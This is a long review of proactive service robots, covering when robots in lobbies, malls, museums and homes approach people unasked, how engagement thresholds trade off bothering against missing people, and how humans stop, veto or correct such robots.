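# Service robots that act without being asked: initiative, human override and accountability

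## What it means for a robot to act without being asked

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial automation. Service robots carry dishes in restaurants, guide visitors through stations and shops, fetch supplies in hospitals, remind older people to take their medicine and vacuum floors at home. Most of them start work when someone presses a button or speaks a command, or at a time someone has scheduled. Over roughly the past fifteen years, a branch of robotics has developed around robots that start tasks themselves. Such a robot may cross a lobby to offer directions, or set out a cereal bowl before its owner reaches the kitchen. Researchers call this proactive behaviour, meaning action that the robot starts on its own judgement, without a request or a stated goal.

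A robot that acts without being asked is appealing because it saves people the work of telling it everything to do. But the people around it need some way to stop, refuse or correct an action that nobody ordered.

The field's standard vocabulary does not settle what initiative is. In *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. A service robot is one in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. ISO calls a robot autonomous to the extent that it can do its intended work without a person stepping in, relying on what it senses and the state it is in. This definition concerns how well a robot handles a task alone and leaves open who chose the task. A draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary*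 (2025), illustrates "autonomous mode" with a service robot waiting for a command, so a robot can be autonomous by ISO's definition and have no initiative.

### Four kinds of behaviour in one lobby

A visitor enters an office building, slows down, looks at her phone, then the floor directory, then the lifts, and stays where she is. A wheeled robot stands beside the reception desk.

Suppose she walks over and asks for the lifts. The robot leads her there, steering around suitcases and slowing when she falls behind. This is autonomy in carrying out a task, because the robot chooses only its path and speed while doing what she asked.

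Scripted interaction is speech or movement fixed in advance and played when a set trigger occurs. For example, a robot might say "Welcome, how can I help you?" whenever its sensor detects someone within two metres. It gives visitors, couriers and cleaners the same greeting every time they pass. The designer decided when the robot would speak by choosing the trigger, so the greeting is not initiative, though it can look like it because the robot speaks first.

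Adaptive engagement is interaction whose start, timing, content or end changes with what the robot perceives or has learned about the person. For example, a robot might wait to greet a visitor until she lowers her phone, shorten the greeting if she looks hurried, switch languages when she answers in French and stop when she turns away. Adaptive engagement can come before or after a request. People do not always prefer it to a script. In interviews reported in *StretchBot* (2026), a small trial of a robot that guides stretching exercises, two of three participants preferred the scripted version because it was smoother and took less thought, while one found the adaptive version more personal.

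Proactive behaviour begins when the robot responds to a person's hesitation even though she has asked for nothing. Its software infers that she may be lost, compares approaching her with leaving her alone, and acts on the result.

In practice, the difference between following a script and making a judgement is one of degree. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022), by a team from SoftBank Robotics Europe, Sorbonne University and Örebro University, criticises an earlier care robot's rules as hard-wired because they tied a user's high blood pressure directly to blood-pressure monitoring. In the team's own approach, the robot works out at run time whether to act now, later or not at all. Autonomy and initiative also tend to increase together. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of a tutoring robot, links higher robot autonomy to more room for the robot to start an interaction itself.

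### Three levels, sorted by what the robot has not been told

Researchers have used "proactive" to describe timing a movement precisely, starting a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions and meeting needs in advance. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) try to organize these uses by classifying robot assistance according to the information the robot lacks.

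At the reactive level, the robot has both the person's goal and an exact description of the person's actions. A receptionist might enter the visitor's room number and specify that the visitor will take the lifts, following one metre behind the robot. Patel and Chernova find such complete knowledge only in rigid settings, such as manufacturing where people follow steps in a predefined order.

At the collaborative level, the robot knows the person's goal but must work out how the person will pursue it. For example, a visitor has asked for room 204, but the robot does not know whether she will take the stairs or stop for coffee on the way. It has to infer her habits from what she has done so far.

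In unprompted assistance, the highest level, the robot helps without being told the person's goal or how the person will act. It can use only the present scene and the record of past events. Patel and Chernova concentrate on this level because it alone spares people the effort of delegating. They judge the robot's help by the value it adds and the effort it saves, compared with the person acting alone.

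The scale measures missing information, so a robot does not rank higher merely because it speaks first. The scripted greeting does not really fit on the scale, because the robot infers nothing about the person it greets.

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, make a different distinction. An anticipatory robot predicts what a person will do, accepts it and prepares for it, while a proactive robot makes the same prediction and tries to change the outcome. They tested this distinction with 24 volunteers, each of whom carried an object towards a robot five metres away, around obstacles that left at least four routes. In the reactive condition, the robot headed for the person's hand. In the anticipatory condition, it headed for the hand's predicted position 2.5 seconds ahead. In the proactive condition, it also mentioned the shorter route when the person took a needlessly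 long one, and asked which they preferred. Volunteers could tell the three behaviours apart. They rated the anticipatory and proactive behaviours above the reactive one on several measures, including comfort and performance, but showed no clear preference between those two.

Under this narrower definition, a lobby robot that calls the lift as the visitor walks towards it is anticipatory. It becomes proactive only when it warns her that this lift does not reach her floor. Patel and Chernova's scheme would place the whole handover task on the collaborative level, since person and robot share a known goal. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how to read experiments, because a "proactive" robot may be one that interrupts people in one laboratory and one that quietly gets things ready in another.

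### Two routes to initiative

A robot that acts without being asked needs a source of reasons to act other than a request. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* distinguishes two such sources, which earlier work had often treated as one.

One basis for acting without being asked is the person's intention. The robot observes what someone is doing, compares it with a list of intentions that people in that setting may have, and helps the person carry out the one that fits best. The team's examples are a robot opening a door that a person is about to walk through, and people pointing a stranger who is holding rubbish towards the bin. In the lobby, the visitor's glances from phone to directory to lifts would match "looking for a meeting room", and the robot would offer to show the way.

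A robot can also act on its predictions about the future. It projects how the situation will develop with and without its own actions, compares how desirable the results are, and acts if doing so leads to a better one. When rain is forecast, the robot advises a person about to go out to take an umbrella, although carrying one is not part of what the person is trying to do. A lobby robot using this approach might tell a visitor leaving through the side exit for a short walk that the door locks at six. Any change in the situation can trigger this reasoning, including one that no human caused.

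Inferring intentions fails when the robot misreads the current situation. The hesitant visitor is a hard case because the team's method assumes that people are rational and pick an action when they know it leads to their goal. Someone who stands still and looks in three directions gives the robot little evidence of a goal, and may just be waiting for a colleague. Foresight fails when the forecast is wrong or when the robot ranks outcomes differently from the person. The team tested each method alone and then both together on a simulated domestic robot, and the combined system took more of the relevant factors into account. The test used one sample case, so it shows that the combination can work but gives little evidence of how often it would be right in a real home.

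### Instructions that nobody speaks aloud

Even when no one has explicitly told a robot to act, people have already given it many instructions. Before the visitor comes in, several people have decided much of what the lobby robot may do with her.

Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describe three days with a talking robot head in a large working church in the United Kingdom. The robot's job was to run an exit survey and answer questions about the building's history. In consultation with their stakeholders, they added a site rule that the robot should end the conversation when a visitor repeatedly strayed from the subject. It did this to one group, and a member of the group responded with a sexist insult. The robot broke off without a member of staff choosing the moment, but it was following a rule that people had agreed on.

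Designers can also set how often a robot takes the lead. *DAC-h3* (2017) describes control software for the humanoid iCub in which internal "drives" decay over time and prompt the robot to act. With slow decay the person led the interaction, and with fast decay the robot dominated it. A middle setting gave a better mix, although the paper presents this as an illustration and does not analyse it in detail. Similarly, in *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, the system already contains the list of possible intentions and the ranking of desirable states before the robot meets anyone.

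Training data influence the robot less visibly. A system like Patel and Chernova's, which learns a household's routines by watching them, treats past behaviour almost as a standing order. If nearly everyone in a lobby robot's training records wanted the lifts, the robot will tend to interpret a visitor's hesitation as a sign that they are looking for the lifts.

These layers matter for accountability because different people control them. ISO's draft vocabulary distinguishes a task program, which sets the robot's specific job, from a control program, which defines its capabilities, actions and responses. Usually only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation. A building manager who finds the robot intrusive may therefore be able to change its job but not how it responds to people.

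### Who can override the robot, and how

An override is any means by which a person stops, vetoes, corrects or takes over what the robot is doing, or takes the robot out of service. Who has each kind of override depends on the robot's design and on the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work.

| Kind of override | What it does | In the lobby | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts movement or speech at once | A guard presses a button as the robot rolls towards a pram | Staff, a remote operator, the person served, and a bystander if the control is in plain reach |
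| Veto | Blocks an action before it starts | The visitor answers "no, thanks" to an offer of directions | The person served, staff, a remote operator |
| Correction | Changes the current action or later ones | The visitor says she wants the café; staff reduce how often the robot approaches people | The person served for the task at hand, staff for lasting settings |
| Takeover | Puts a person in direct control | Someone in another city drives the robot out of a doorway | A remote operator, trained staff |
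| Withdrawal from service | Ends the robot's work until someone readmits it | The manager parks it in a cupboard for the week | The deployer, and the manufacturer where it keeps remote access |

A remote operator is a person who watches one or more robots from elsewhere and can control them. A bystander is a person near the robot who is neither its user nor its operator. ISO's 2021 vocabulary defines an operator as someone "designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation"; visitors and bystanders have not been designated to do this. Organisations that run robots among such people also have duties. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a standard on safety management for services that use robots, covers the risks that remain when robots mix with trained and untrained people.

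A person uses an emergency stop to halt hazardous motion at once, and engineers categorize these stops by how they cut power. A protective stop is triggered by the robot's own safety system, for example when someone comes too close. ISO's draft specifies that a protective stop keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart easily. If the visitor steps back, the robot may therefore resume the approach she was backing away from. In the draft's "semi-autonomous mode", a person can override the program by steering, but the program can override that steering to avoid a collision.

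A spoken stop command that passes through a robot's conversation software fails whenever that software has wrong information about what the robot's body is doing. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) transcribes an example from a Paris science museum in 2022, involving Pepper, a child-sized humanoid. A visitor asked for a joke, but the robot kept dancing. It then told him that if he wanted it to stop dancing, he only had to say so. When he did, the robot replied that it could not stop because it was not currently dancing. Everyone laughed, and a bystander described the robot as trolling him. The exchange was harmless, but a physical stop control avoids depending on the conversation software.

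### No command to cancel

A person who gives a robot a command knows what it was for and can withdraw it. A visitor approached by a proactive robot, however, learns of its plan when it is already moving. She can stop it, but that doesn't change the inference that led it to approach her, so the next pause in front of the directory may trigger the same behaviour. An override therefore has to correct the robot's judgement as well as its movement. Patel and Chernova include a modest version of this. Their simulated user can accept, undo or redirect what the robot has done, and the robot temporarily avoids an action the user has just rejected.

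A person can veto a robot's action only if the robot announces it first. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu had their robot ask before changing the plan because it could not know why the person had taken the longer route, and the person might have had a good reason. But asking means that someone who wants to be left alone must first answer a question.

Forbidding robots to speak first would prevent these problems, but it would also prevent the help. *When May I Help You?* (2026), an experiment in which pairs of people worked through an escape room with a humanoid robot, notes that a robot that waits to be addressed may preserve people's control but miss chances to assist, while one that contributes unasked may interrupt them. In the church, Blair and colleagues saw many visitors pass without noticing the robot.

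They also met people who had noticed the robot and wanted nothing to do with it. One used ChatGPT happily on a phone but did not want others to see them "using AI in public". Another feared that the robot would start talking, disturb the quiet and draw stares. Walking into a church did not mean that either had agreed to deal with a robot. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) raises the same problem with a vacuum cleaner that meets its owner's guests, since it is unclear whether a robot can presume consent from people who merely happen to be in the room. Researchers have often dealt with this by asking permission from whoever runs the place. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of moving trash barrels controlled by hidden operators, the team had written permission from the body managing the site and sought consent afterwards from people recorded actively interacting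 with a barrel. It did not ask passers-by who were only incidentally involved, because it considered their encounters trivial. That reasoning is defensible for a slow barrel but weaker for a robot that picks out individuals and speaks to them.

Acting without being asked is harder still around groups. If the hesitant visitor has a friend with her, the robot's approach affects both. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of proactive robots among groups and found that the most common failure, in 18 of them, was neglecting the people the robot was not addressing. In nine, the robot spoke to one person before the group had decided whether to engage. The people left out direct no signals at the robot, so a system that models people one at a time cannot detect the problem. If the friend wants the robot to go away, she cannot override it unless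 the deployer has provided a way to do so that works without the robot noticing her.

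## Mall and lobby robots that decide whom to approach

A robot that approaches strangers in a mall or lobby has a few seconds to pick someone, reach them and speak. It can usually judge them only by how they move and where they look. The systems researchers have tried in public buildings use quite different hardware but follow roughly the same steps. At each step, the robot can bother someone who wants nothing or overlook someone who needs help.

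### From tracking to speaking

The robot first has to know where people are. The Japanese research institute ATR recorded people's walking paths around a robot in an Osaka shopping centre, and its *Dataset* gives each person's position, speed, direction of travel and facing direction from moment to moment. A robot's own cameras can supply some of this, but people block one another from view, so some teams mount sensors around the site instead.

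A robot that approaches people must predict where they will be, because people walk faster than many of these robots. For example, a robot that moves at 0.7 metres per second and stands four metres to the side of a visitor's path needs almost six seconds to reach the path. A visitor walking at 1.3 metres per second covers more than seven metres in that time. The robot must therefore choose her while she is still that far from the point where they will meet, and head for that point.

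Next the robot estimates whether she is open to contact. It usually judges this from distance, speed and gaze, but gaze is easy to overrate. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of an urban robot with hidden operators, most passers-by never noticed the robot, and most of those who did stared at it without slowing down. A sound cue drew more looks but did not significantly increase further engagement. A change of course is better evidence. In the Osaka recordings, some people who meant to talk to the robot first walked in another direction and then turned towards it.

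A robot should approach a person from the front, where the person can see it coming, and show what it is about to do before it speaks. *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024) describes a robot that offers chocolates by turning to a person, lighting its LEDs yellow and holding out a box whose lid opens by itself. Few robots have a purpose that obvious. In *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), where robotic benches moved about a university library, people judged the benches' purpose partly from how the timing of the benches' gestures matched their own actions. Five participants assumed that the benches might deliver books.

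A robot's greeting can also come at the wrong moment or collide with the visitor's own. In *When to Say "Hi"*, Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues (2025) used 201 conversations with a talking robot head at the Deutsches Museum Bonn to train software to work out from a visitor's body language when the greeting should come and who would speak first. Each conversation involved only one visitor, which makes the problem easier than in most lobbies.

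If the person shows no interest, the robot has to give up, and its designers choose how quickly. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026) represent the robot's desire for contact as a value between −1 and 1. The robot uses the person's movements to estimate their acceptance of contact on the same scale. At each update, it moves its own value toward the person's by a fixed fraction of the gap, which the paper calls "consideration". If the robot starts at 0.5 and the person stays at −0.5, the robot reaches 0, the point of indifference, after about 69 updates with a fraction of 0.01 and about 693 with a fraction of 0.001.

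Sakamoto and Takeuchi tested the model in virtual reality. Participants walked on a treadmill past the robot, usually to reach a pole on the other side. The robot hindered them when its consideration was set low, but not when it was set higher. When participants wanted an object the robot was holding, it came to meet them at every setting. Participants had tasks to finish and knew it was an experiment, so a designer can learn little from the result about how soon a real shopper loses patience.

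### The early field studies

In 2009, Satake and colleagues published a paper on how robots should approach people, and in 2013 they described a robot for a Japanese shopping mall. The robot looked for people at long range, predicted where they would go and what they would do, and chose someone who did not seem busy and whom it could reach from the front. Once close, it turned its body in response to the person's reaction. In the mall, 55.9% of its approaches succeeded, compared with 35.1% for a simpler method.

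To avoid approaching people who do not want it (false positives), the planner skips those who look busy. It has no comparable method to avoid missing people who need help (false negatives). The success rate covers only people the robot approached, so a planner could score higher by approaching only the easiest targets.

Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015) modelled a robot's behaviour on human staff in a mall, who neither spoke to everyone in sight nor waited for visitors to speak first. Staff took a few steps to meet visitors who walked towards them, and when they could not tell what a visitor intended, they made it clear that they were available. The team gave the robot both habits and tested it in a real mall, where it was less intrusive to pedestrians and still started conversations. Showing availability reduces both unwanted approaches and missed chances to help, because it offers people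 an opening they can ignore.

The recordings behind this work also show that a false positive is hard to define. ATR sorted them into 63 paths of people who intended to talk to the robot and 67 of people who did not. The second set includes people who had no interest at first but started talking after the robot approached them. Satake's planner would presumably have counted these people as successes, while software that looks for an existing wish to talk would have left them alone.

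*Directions Robot* (Bohus, Saw and Horvitz, 2014) describes a robot that stood on a table facing the lifts in a Microsoft building, so it could not approach anyone. It greeted people and directed them to offices and meeting rooms. The software estimated the probability that each person in view wanted to engage, using the size and position of their face and how often they looked straight at the robot. The robot said "Hi!" when this probability was above 0.8, and ended the conversation when the probability that someone wanted to leave passed 0.8.

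In the first week, 18% of the robot's 249 conversations were false starts, mostly with people who happened to walk close by. The team then replaced the hand-written rule with a model trained on three days of labelled video. False starts fell to 6% of 250 conversations, but the share of properly started conversations that the robot cut short rose from 8% to 22%. By these figures, the robot made about 62 errors in the first week and 67 in the second, so the new model mainly replaced false starts with early endings. This was a change for the worse, because Bohus and colleagues judged a stray "Hi!" to be a minor error, whereas people who were still talking to the robot were sometimes startled when it broke off.

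They did not count the people the robot should have greeted but didn't. They suggested that the robot might call out an offer of help to someone who hesitates, glances back and forth and looks at a smartphone, but left that case for future work. Twelve years later, *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the robot maker AgiBot, lists using a phone among the ordinary activities that a robot should not interrupt. Both readings of phone use are reasonable, because from across a lobby a person following a map looks much like a person answering a message.

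### Where to set the threshold

A threshold of 0.8 implies a judgement that bothering someone is four times as bad as missing someone who would welcome an approach, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. Let *p* be the probability that a person would welcome an approach, *B* the harm of bothering someone and *M* the harm of missing someone. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *B* if the robot approaches and *p* × *M* if it stays away, so it should approach when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *M*). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. One version of the chocolate robot in *A Service Robot in the Wild* uses a threshold of 0.85, which implies a ratio of nearly six.

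Suppose that 100 people cross a lobby and the robot accurately estimates the probability that each would welcome help. Its estimate is 0.9 for ten people, 0.6 for another ten, 0.3 for twenty and 0.05 for the remaining sixty. On average, 24 of the 100 would welcome help.

| Policy | People approached | Bothered | Missed | Total cost if missing is 3 times as bad | Total cost if bothering is 4 times as bad |
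|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach nobody | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 | 24 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 46 | 19 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 29 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 40 | 19 | 3 | 28 | 79 |
| Approach everyone | 100 | 76 | 0 | 76 | 304 |

At a hospital entrance, where lost visitors miss appointments, the best threshold is 0.25 if failing to approach them is three times as bad as approaching someone needlessly. Where people mostly want to be left alone, the best threshold is 0.8. By this reasoning, the Directions Robot's threshold of 0.8 was too high for starting conversations if a needless greeting does little harm, and too low for ending them if a needless goodbye does serious harm. Bohus and colleagues concede that it was too low for ending them.

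Designers also have to decide what counts as a welcome approach. The Directions Robot rightly started 235 conversations in its second week, but the team, counting cautiously on purpose, attributed only 14% of them to a real need for directions. Many of the rest came from curiosity about a new machine. A deployer who counts those as successes will set a lower threshold for approaching people than one who cares only about lost visitors, and may have to raise it once the novelty wears off.

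The table gives the robot two options, but a third can be better than both. Each of the twenty people has a 0.3 chance of wanting help, and the penalty is still 1 for bothering someone and 3 for missing someone who wants help. Speaking to all of them gives an expected penalty of 14, and leaving them all alone gives 18. Suppose the robot instead turns silently towards them, with a penalty of 0.1 per person, and four of the six who want help respond. The total then falls to 8. Kato's robot used much the same tactic when it showed that it was available.

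Bohus and Horvitz (2014), in *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, applied the idea to the end of a conversation. When the Directions Robot could not tell whether someone was leaving, it slowly said "So…" and used the extra time to watch. They also rewrote the rule for detecting departures. With closeness *c*, stillness *s* and attention *a* each scored from 0 to 1, the probability that a person is leaving is

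1 − *c* × (1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*))

A visitor who stands close (0.9) and still (0.9) but turns to a friend (attention 0.1) scores about 0.18, so the robot continues the conversation. If she walks off, and closeness and stillness both drop to 0.2, she scores about 0.94. Bohus and Horvitz tuned this rule to avoid premature goodbyes, knowing that the robot would sometimes keep talking to people who were already leaving. They then trained a second model to predict departures a few seconds ahead.

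### People who arrive together

Turning to a friend caused so much trouble because users were usually not alone. In the second week, two or more people were in view during 57% of the Directions Robot's conversations. The robot wrongly ended 28% of its conversations when several people were present, compared with 14% when there was only one.

In 38 of the 63 studies (60.3%) reviewed by Tanjim and colleagues, the robot treated people who were together as separate targets and judged each by their own gaze, distance, posture and speech. Twenty of those papers do not mention this as a limitation. In 29 studies, including four of the 38, the robot used some property of the group, such as how much each member had spoken, but almost entirely after the conversation had begun. None of the studies used group-aware behaviour to enter a group.

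The review sorts the resulting failures into three kinds. "Engagement misdetection", which it found in six studies, means misreading a signal between members of a group. The Directions Robot, for example, mistook a glance at a companion for a sign of leaving. "Social ratification blindness" means speaking to one person too early. When a robotic rubbish bin rolled up to people sitting together, they exchanged glances before turning to it. A robot that speaks to one person before such an exchange pushes her into answering for everyone. In an experiment that illustrates "bystander neglect", participants broke the robot's intended pattern of conversation to bring an ignored companion back in.

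Tanjim and colleagues regard these failures as a causal chain in which the robot misreads a signal, skips the group's decision as a result, and then excludes people. Their counts fit this chain loosely at best. At least three studies report neglect without either supposed cause, which is possible because a robot can read one person correctly and still ignore her friend. The coding also required interpretation, since most of the studies were not designed to measure effects on groups.

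No robot enters groups with any awareness of them, although engineers have worked on approaching groups for years. *Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a review of the computing involved, covers methods for detecting groups from body positions and gestures and for finding an approach angle that suits every member. A robot can use these methods to choose where to stand, but they don't show whether the group wants company, which the robot has to judge from a brief look. Tanjim and colleagues recommend that the robot signal that it is available and wait for the group to respond, much as Kato's mall staff did with individuals.

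### How a passer-by can refuse

A passer-by usually cannot reach a stop button or access the robot's settings. She can ignore the robot, decline or walk away, but these responses work as overrides only if the robot treats them as refusals.

For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected such refusals on purpose. Over five days in a university café, a hidden researcher steered a rubbish barrel on wheels towards customers, including people who were busy, and sometimes approached them from behind. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone putting rubbish in the barrel and 64 with the robot leaving people who showed no interest. The acceptance rate of about 40% is a poor guide to how a well-behaved robot would do, because the operator deliberately chose bad moments. Flyers told customers that entering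 the café counted as consent to the study. Customers who did not want to take part had to eat elsewhere or ask the team afterwards to remove their data.

It was not always clear whether people who ignored the robot had noticed it. Two experts who labelled the video treated looking away as a sign of actively ignoring the robot, and carrying on as before as a sign of not having noticed it. But Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some people carry on deliberately to show that they are not interested. The people labelled as not noticing may therefore include some who have already refused the robot's help as well as some who might still welcome it.

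Their software uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that interprets video and text, to make this judgement. Simple detectors register when someone's gaze shifts or the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone. The model then interprets a two-second clip, and the robot approaches, leaves or keeps probing, which means staying nearby to gather more evidence. To measure its uncertainty, the system samples five interpretations of the same clip. If they disagree too much, the robot probes. Probing suits an undecided customer, but when a customer refuses subtly, the robot stays near her for as long as the model cannot interpret the refusal. The software also judges each clip separately, so a clear refusal in one clip does not affect how it judges the next. Bu and colleagues tested the system on replayed café recordings, so customers could not react to its choices.

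Walking away is easier for a robot to detect. One version of the chocolate robot turns to anyone who comes close enough and follows that person with its body until they are out of range. The Directions Robot ended an encounter silently if the person left near the start, and said "Well, catch you later then" if they left halfway through. However, it could greet the same person again a few seconds later. An employee's small child, whose face was hard to track at the edge of the table, set off 51 encounters, many in quick succession. The team excluded these encounters from its figures.

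The Directions Robot asked people whether they needed directions, which gave them a chance to refuse aloud. Feng and colleagues say that after a refusal, a robot should stop its approach and not press the offer, though it may briefly acknowledge the refusal. They score how a robot handles refusals separately from missed chances and needless interruptions, because a person can decline only after an offer. A robot that rarely offers anything will rarely ignore a refusal, so a single combined score could make it look considerate. They played recorded scenes to five real-time AI services of the kind that could run such a robot, and none performed consistently well across all the tests.

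Their standard covers the current approach but not what the robot should do when the same person walks back through the lobby ten minutes later. Bohus and colleagues wanted their robot to remember earlier encounters so that it could greet returning visitors sensibly. The same memory could let a robot keep respecting a refusal, but the robot would have to recognise and keep a record of someone who had just declined to deal with it.

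## Experiments comparing scripted, fixed and adaptive initiative

Experiments give only moderate support to the idea that people prefer a robot that adjusts to them, for example by remembering an earlier refusal, over one that follows the same script at every meeting. The experiments are hard to compare because "adaptive" can refer to any of several changes.

### One conversation, two designs

A man in a department store looks at kettles while talking on the phone. A robot waits at the end of the aisle.

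If the robot follows a script, it announces that kettles are 20% off as soon as its sensor detects the customer within two metres, then asks whether he would like a recommendation. He shakes his head and continues his phone call, but the script accepts only a spoken answer, so the robot repeats the question ten seconds later. He says no, and the robot wishes him a pleasant day. When he comes back for another look five minutes later, the sensor detects him again and the robot restarts the script.

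An adaptive robot waits until the customer has put his phone away and looked back and forth between two kettles. Then it asks if he would like to know how they differ. He asks which is quieter, and the robot answers that question without mentioning the discount. When he turns to show the kettle to his daughter, it stops talking and moves back. When he comes back, it stays quiet unless he speaks to it.

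| | Script | Adaptive robot | How adapting can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anyone within two metres | Signs that he is undecided | He has already chosen and is waiting for his daughter |
| Timing | At once | After the phone call | He leaves before the robot speaks |
| Content | The discount, then a standard recommendation | An answer to his question | The answer is false, and nobody at the shop has checked it |
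| Memory | None | His question, and whether he wanted help | The robot takes someone else for him, or keeps data he never agreed to give |
| Ending | A farewell after "yes" or "no" | When he turns away | He only glanced aside and wanted to hear more |

A designer can change each row of the table independently. An experiment that changes all five at once may show that people prefer one robot, but not why. The script also has a practical advantage, because shop staff soon learn exactly what the robot will do and can warn customers or switch it off during a busy hour.

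### How much initiative a shop robot should take

In *Design and Evaluation of Service Robot's Proactivity in Decision-Making Support Process*, Peng and colleagues (2019) varied how much initiative a robot took when helping people choose a product. At the low level, the robot only reacted. At the medium level, it took the initiative but recommended products only after the person confirmed that they wanted help. At the high level, it recommended products without waiting for confirmation. Each of the 36 participants tried all three levels.

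Participants found the highly proactive robot inappropriate, although it gave them a lot of information. The moderately proactive robot narrowed their options and kept them engaged in the decision. The robot with low proactivity gave them more control, but they might never discover what it could do for them.

In the kettle aisle, the man would have to give one short answer at the medium level, while at the high level he would have to listen to a recommendation before he could turn it down. Because everyone tries all three levels, individual attitudes to robots influence the results less, but participants can more easily guess what the researchers are comparing.

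Peng and colleagues compared fixed levels of initiative. Their results suggest that a shop robot should usually ask before helping, but don't show whether it would do better to ask some customers and help others without asking.

### A household robot that varied its initiative

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues studied that question in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (2022), using Kurt, a wheeled household robot with a gripper arm. They recruited 200 people through a German crowdworking website and kept 163 for the analysis. Participants watched videos filmed from the point of view of Kurt's owner. At each decision, the video paused and they chose the owner's reply from a menu.

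The team divided participants into five groups. In four of them, Kurt took the same amount of initiative throughout:

- With no initiative, Kurt waited nearby until the owner asked for help.
- With notification, Kurt remarked that the owner had been shopping and left it there.
- With suggestion, Kurt also offered to put the groceries away.
- With intervention, Kurt announced that it was putting them away and began, and the owner could tell it to stop.

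For the fifth group, Kurt's initiative varied from scene to scene, which the team called the adaptive strategy. They chose the level for each scene in advance, using published etiquette guidelines and their own judgement. A hidden operator moved the robot and a screenplay fixed its words, so this strategy was also scripted and did not require Kurt to infer what anyone wanted.

Kraus and colleagues measured how often participants accepted or requested Kurt's help. The adaptive Kurt used one of the fixed strategies in each scene, so its results can be compared directly with theirs.

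| Scene | What the adaptive Kurt did | Help accepted, adaptive group | Help accepted, fixed group with the same behaviour | Help accepted, intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries on the table | Offered to put them away | 93% | 96% | 88% |
| Newspaper the owner is still reading | Waited | 54% | 65% | 20% |
| No cola left | Mentioned that there were other drinks | 93% | 87% | 63% |
| Empty bottle on the table | Began to clear it away | 93% | 88% | 88% |
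| Average | | 83% | 84% | 65% |

The adaptive group had the highest average of the five, at 83%. The no-initiative and notification groups each averaged 77%, and the suggestion group 62%. But the fixed groups averaged 84% in the scenes where the robot behaved as it did for the adaptive group. The advantage therefore came from choosing a suitable behaviour for each scene, and participants gained nothing further from having a single robot that varied its behaviour. In the newspaper scene, Kurt waited in both the adaptive group and the matching fixed group, yet their results differed by 11 points, which gives an idea of how much chance affects these figures.

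Acceptance is an awkward measure of success in that scene because the team expected people to want no help. The owner had left the newspaper to answer the phone and meant to finish reading it. But in the group where Kurt always waited to be asked, 65% asked it to tidy up. When Kurt started tidying unasked, only 20% let it finish. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to change their plans when the robot stays in the background.

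The same figures show that about four in five participants overrode Kurt to stop it from removing the newspaper, but only about one in eight did so for the bottle. Kurt took the same amount of initiative both times, so a robot would learn little from counting how often people stop it unless it also recorded what it was doing. The videos made stopping unusually easy, because the robot froze while the participant read the menu. In a real living room, the robot might throw the newspaper away while its owner was on the phone.

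### Whether people trusted the adaptive robot more

Participants rated their trust in Kurt on a seven-point scale, once after the newspaper scene and again at the end. Kraus and colleagues subtracted each person's general willingness to trust automated systems from these ratings. The final corrected ratings were 0.43 for the adaptive group, −0.22 for the intervention group and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the other three groups.

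The adaptive group's trust was about 0.7 standard deviations above the intervention group's, a fairly large difference, and 0.3 to 0.4 above the other groups'. These figures are estimated from the team's averages and spreads, because the team did not publish standardised effect sizes. The five groups differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.047), but no two groups did after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

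The correction for general trust also makes a large difference. The adaptive group happened to be the least trusting before meeting Kurt, with an average of 4.83, so subtracting general trust favoured it. Adding the starting averages back gives 5.26 for the adaptive group and 5.37 for the group whose Kurt always made suggestions.

Kraus and colleagues put more weight on the rise in trust during the experiment in the adaptive group (p = 0.036). Trust also rose in the intervention group (p = 0.029). Kurt cleared away the empty bottle without asking in only these two groups, just before the final questionnaire. This useful act may have raised trust whether or not the robot had adapted earlier.

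The team accepted their hypothesis that adapting to people's expectations increases trust, but rejected the hypothesis that it makes people accept the robot more, because ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not favour the adaptive Kurt. Participants rated it 5.29 out of 7 for adaptiveness, lower than the 5.92 they gave the Kurt that always made suggestions. The evidence best supports the conclusion that acting without asking can damage trust when the action is unwelcome. It gives much weaker support for varying the robot's initiative instead of always making a polite offer.

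Interactive videos are also weaker evidence than meetings with a robot. Participants did not have to move out of Kurt's way or listen to its motors while trying to read. They also heard the owner say what he was thinking, including that he had not finished the newspaper, which a real robot would have to guess. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge the lack of face-to-face contact as a limitation, but they point to other research in which online and laboratory ratings of robots agreed, and to a small study of their own in which people gave a proactive Kurt good ratings in a realistic setting.

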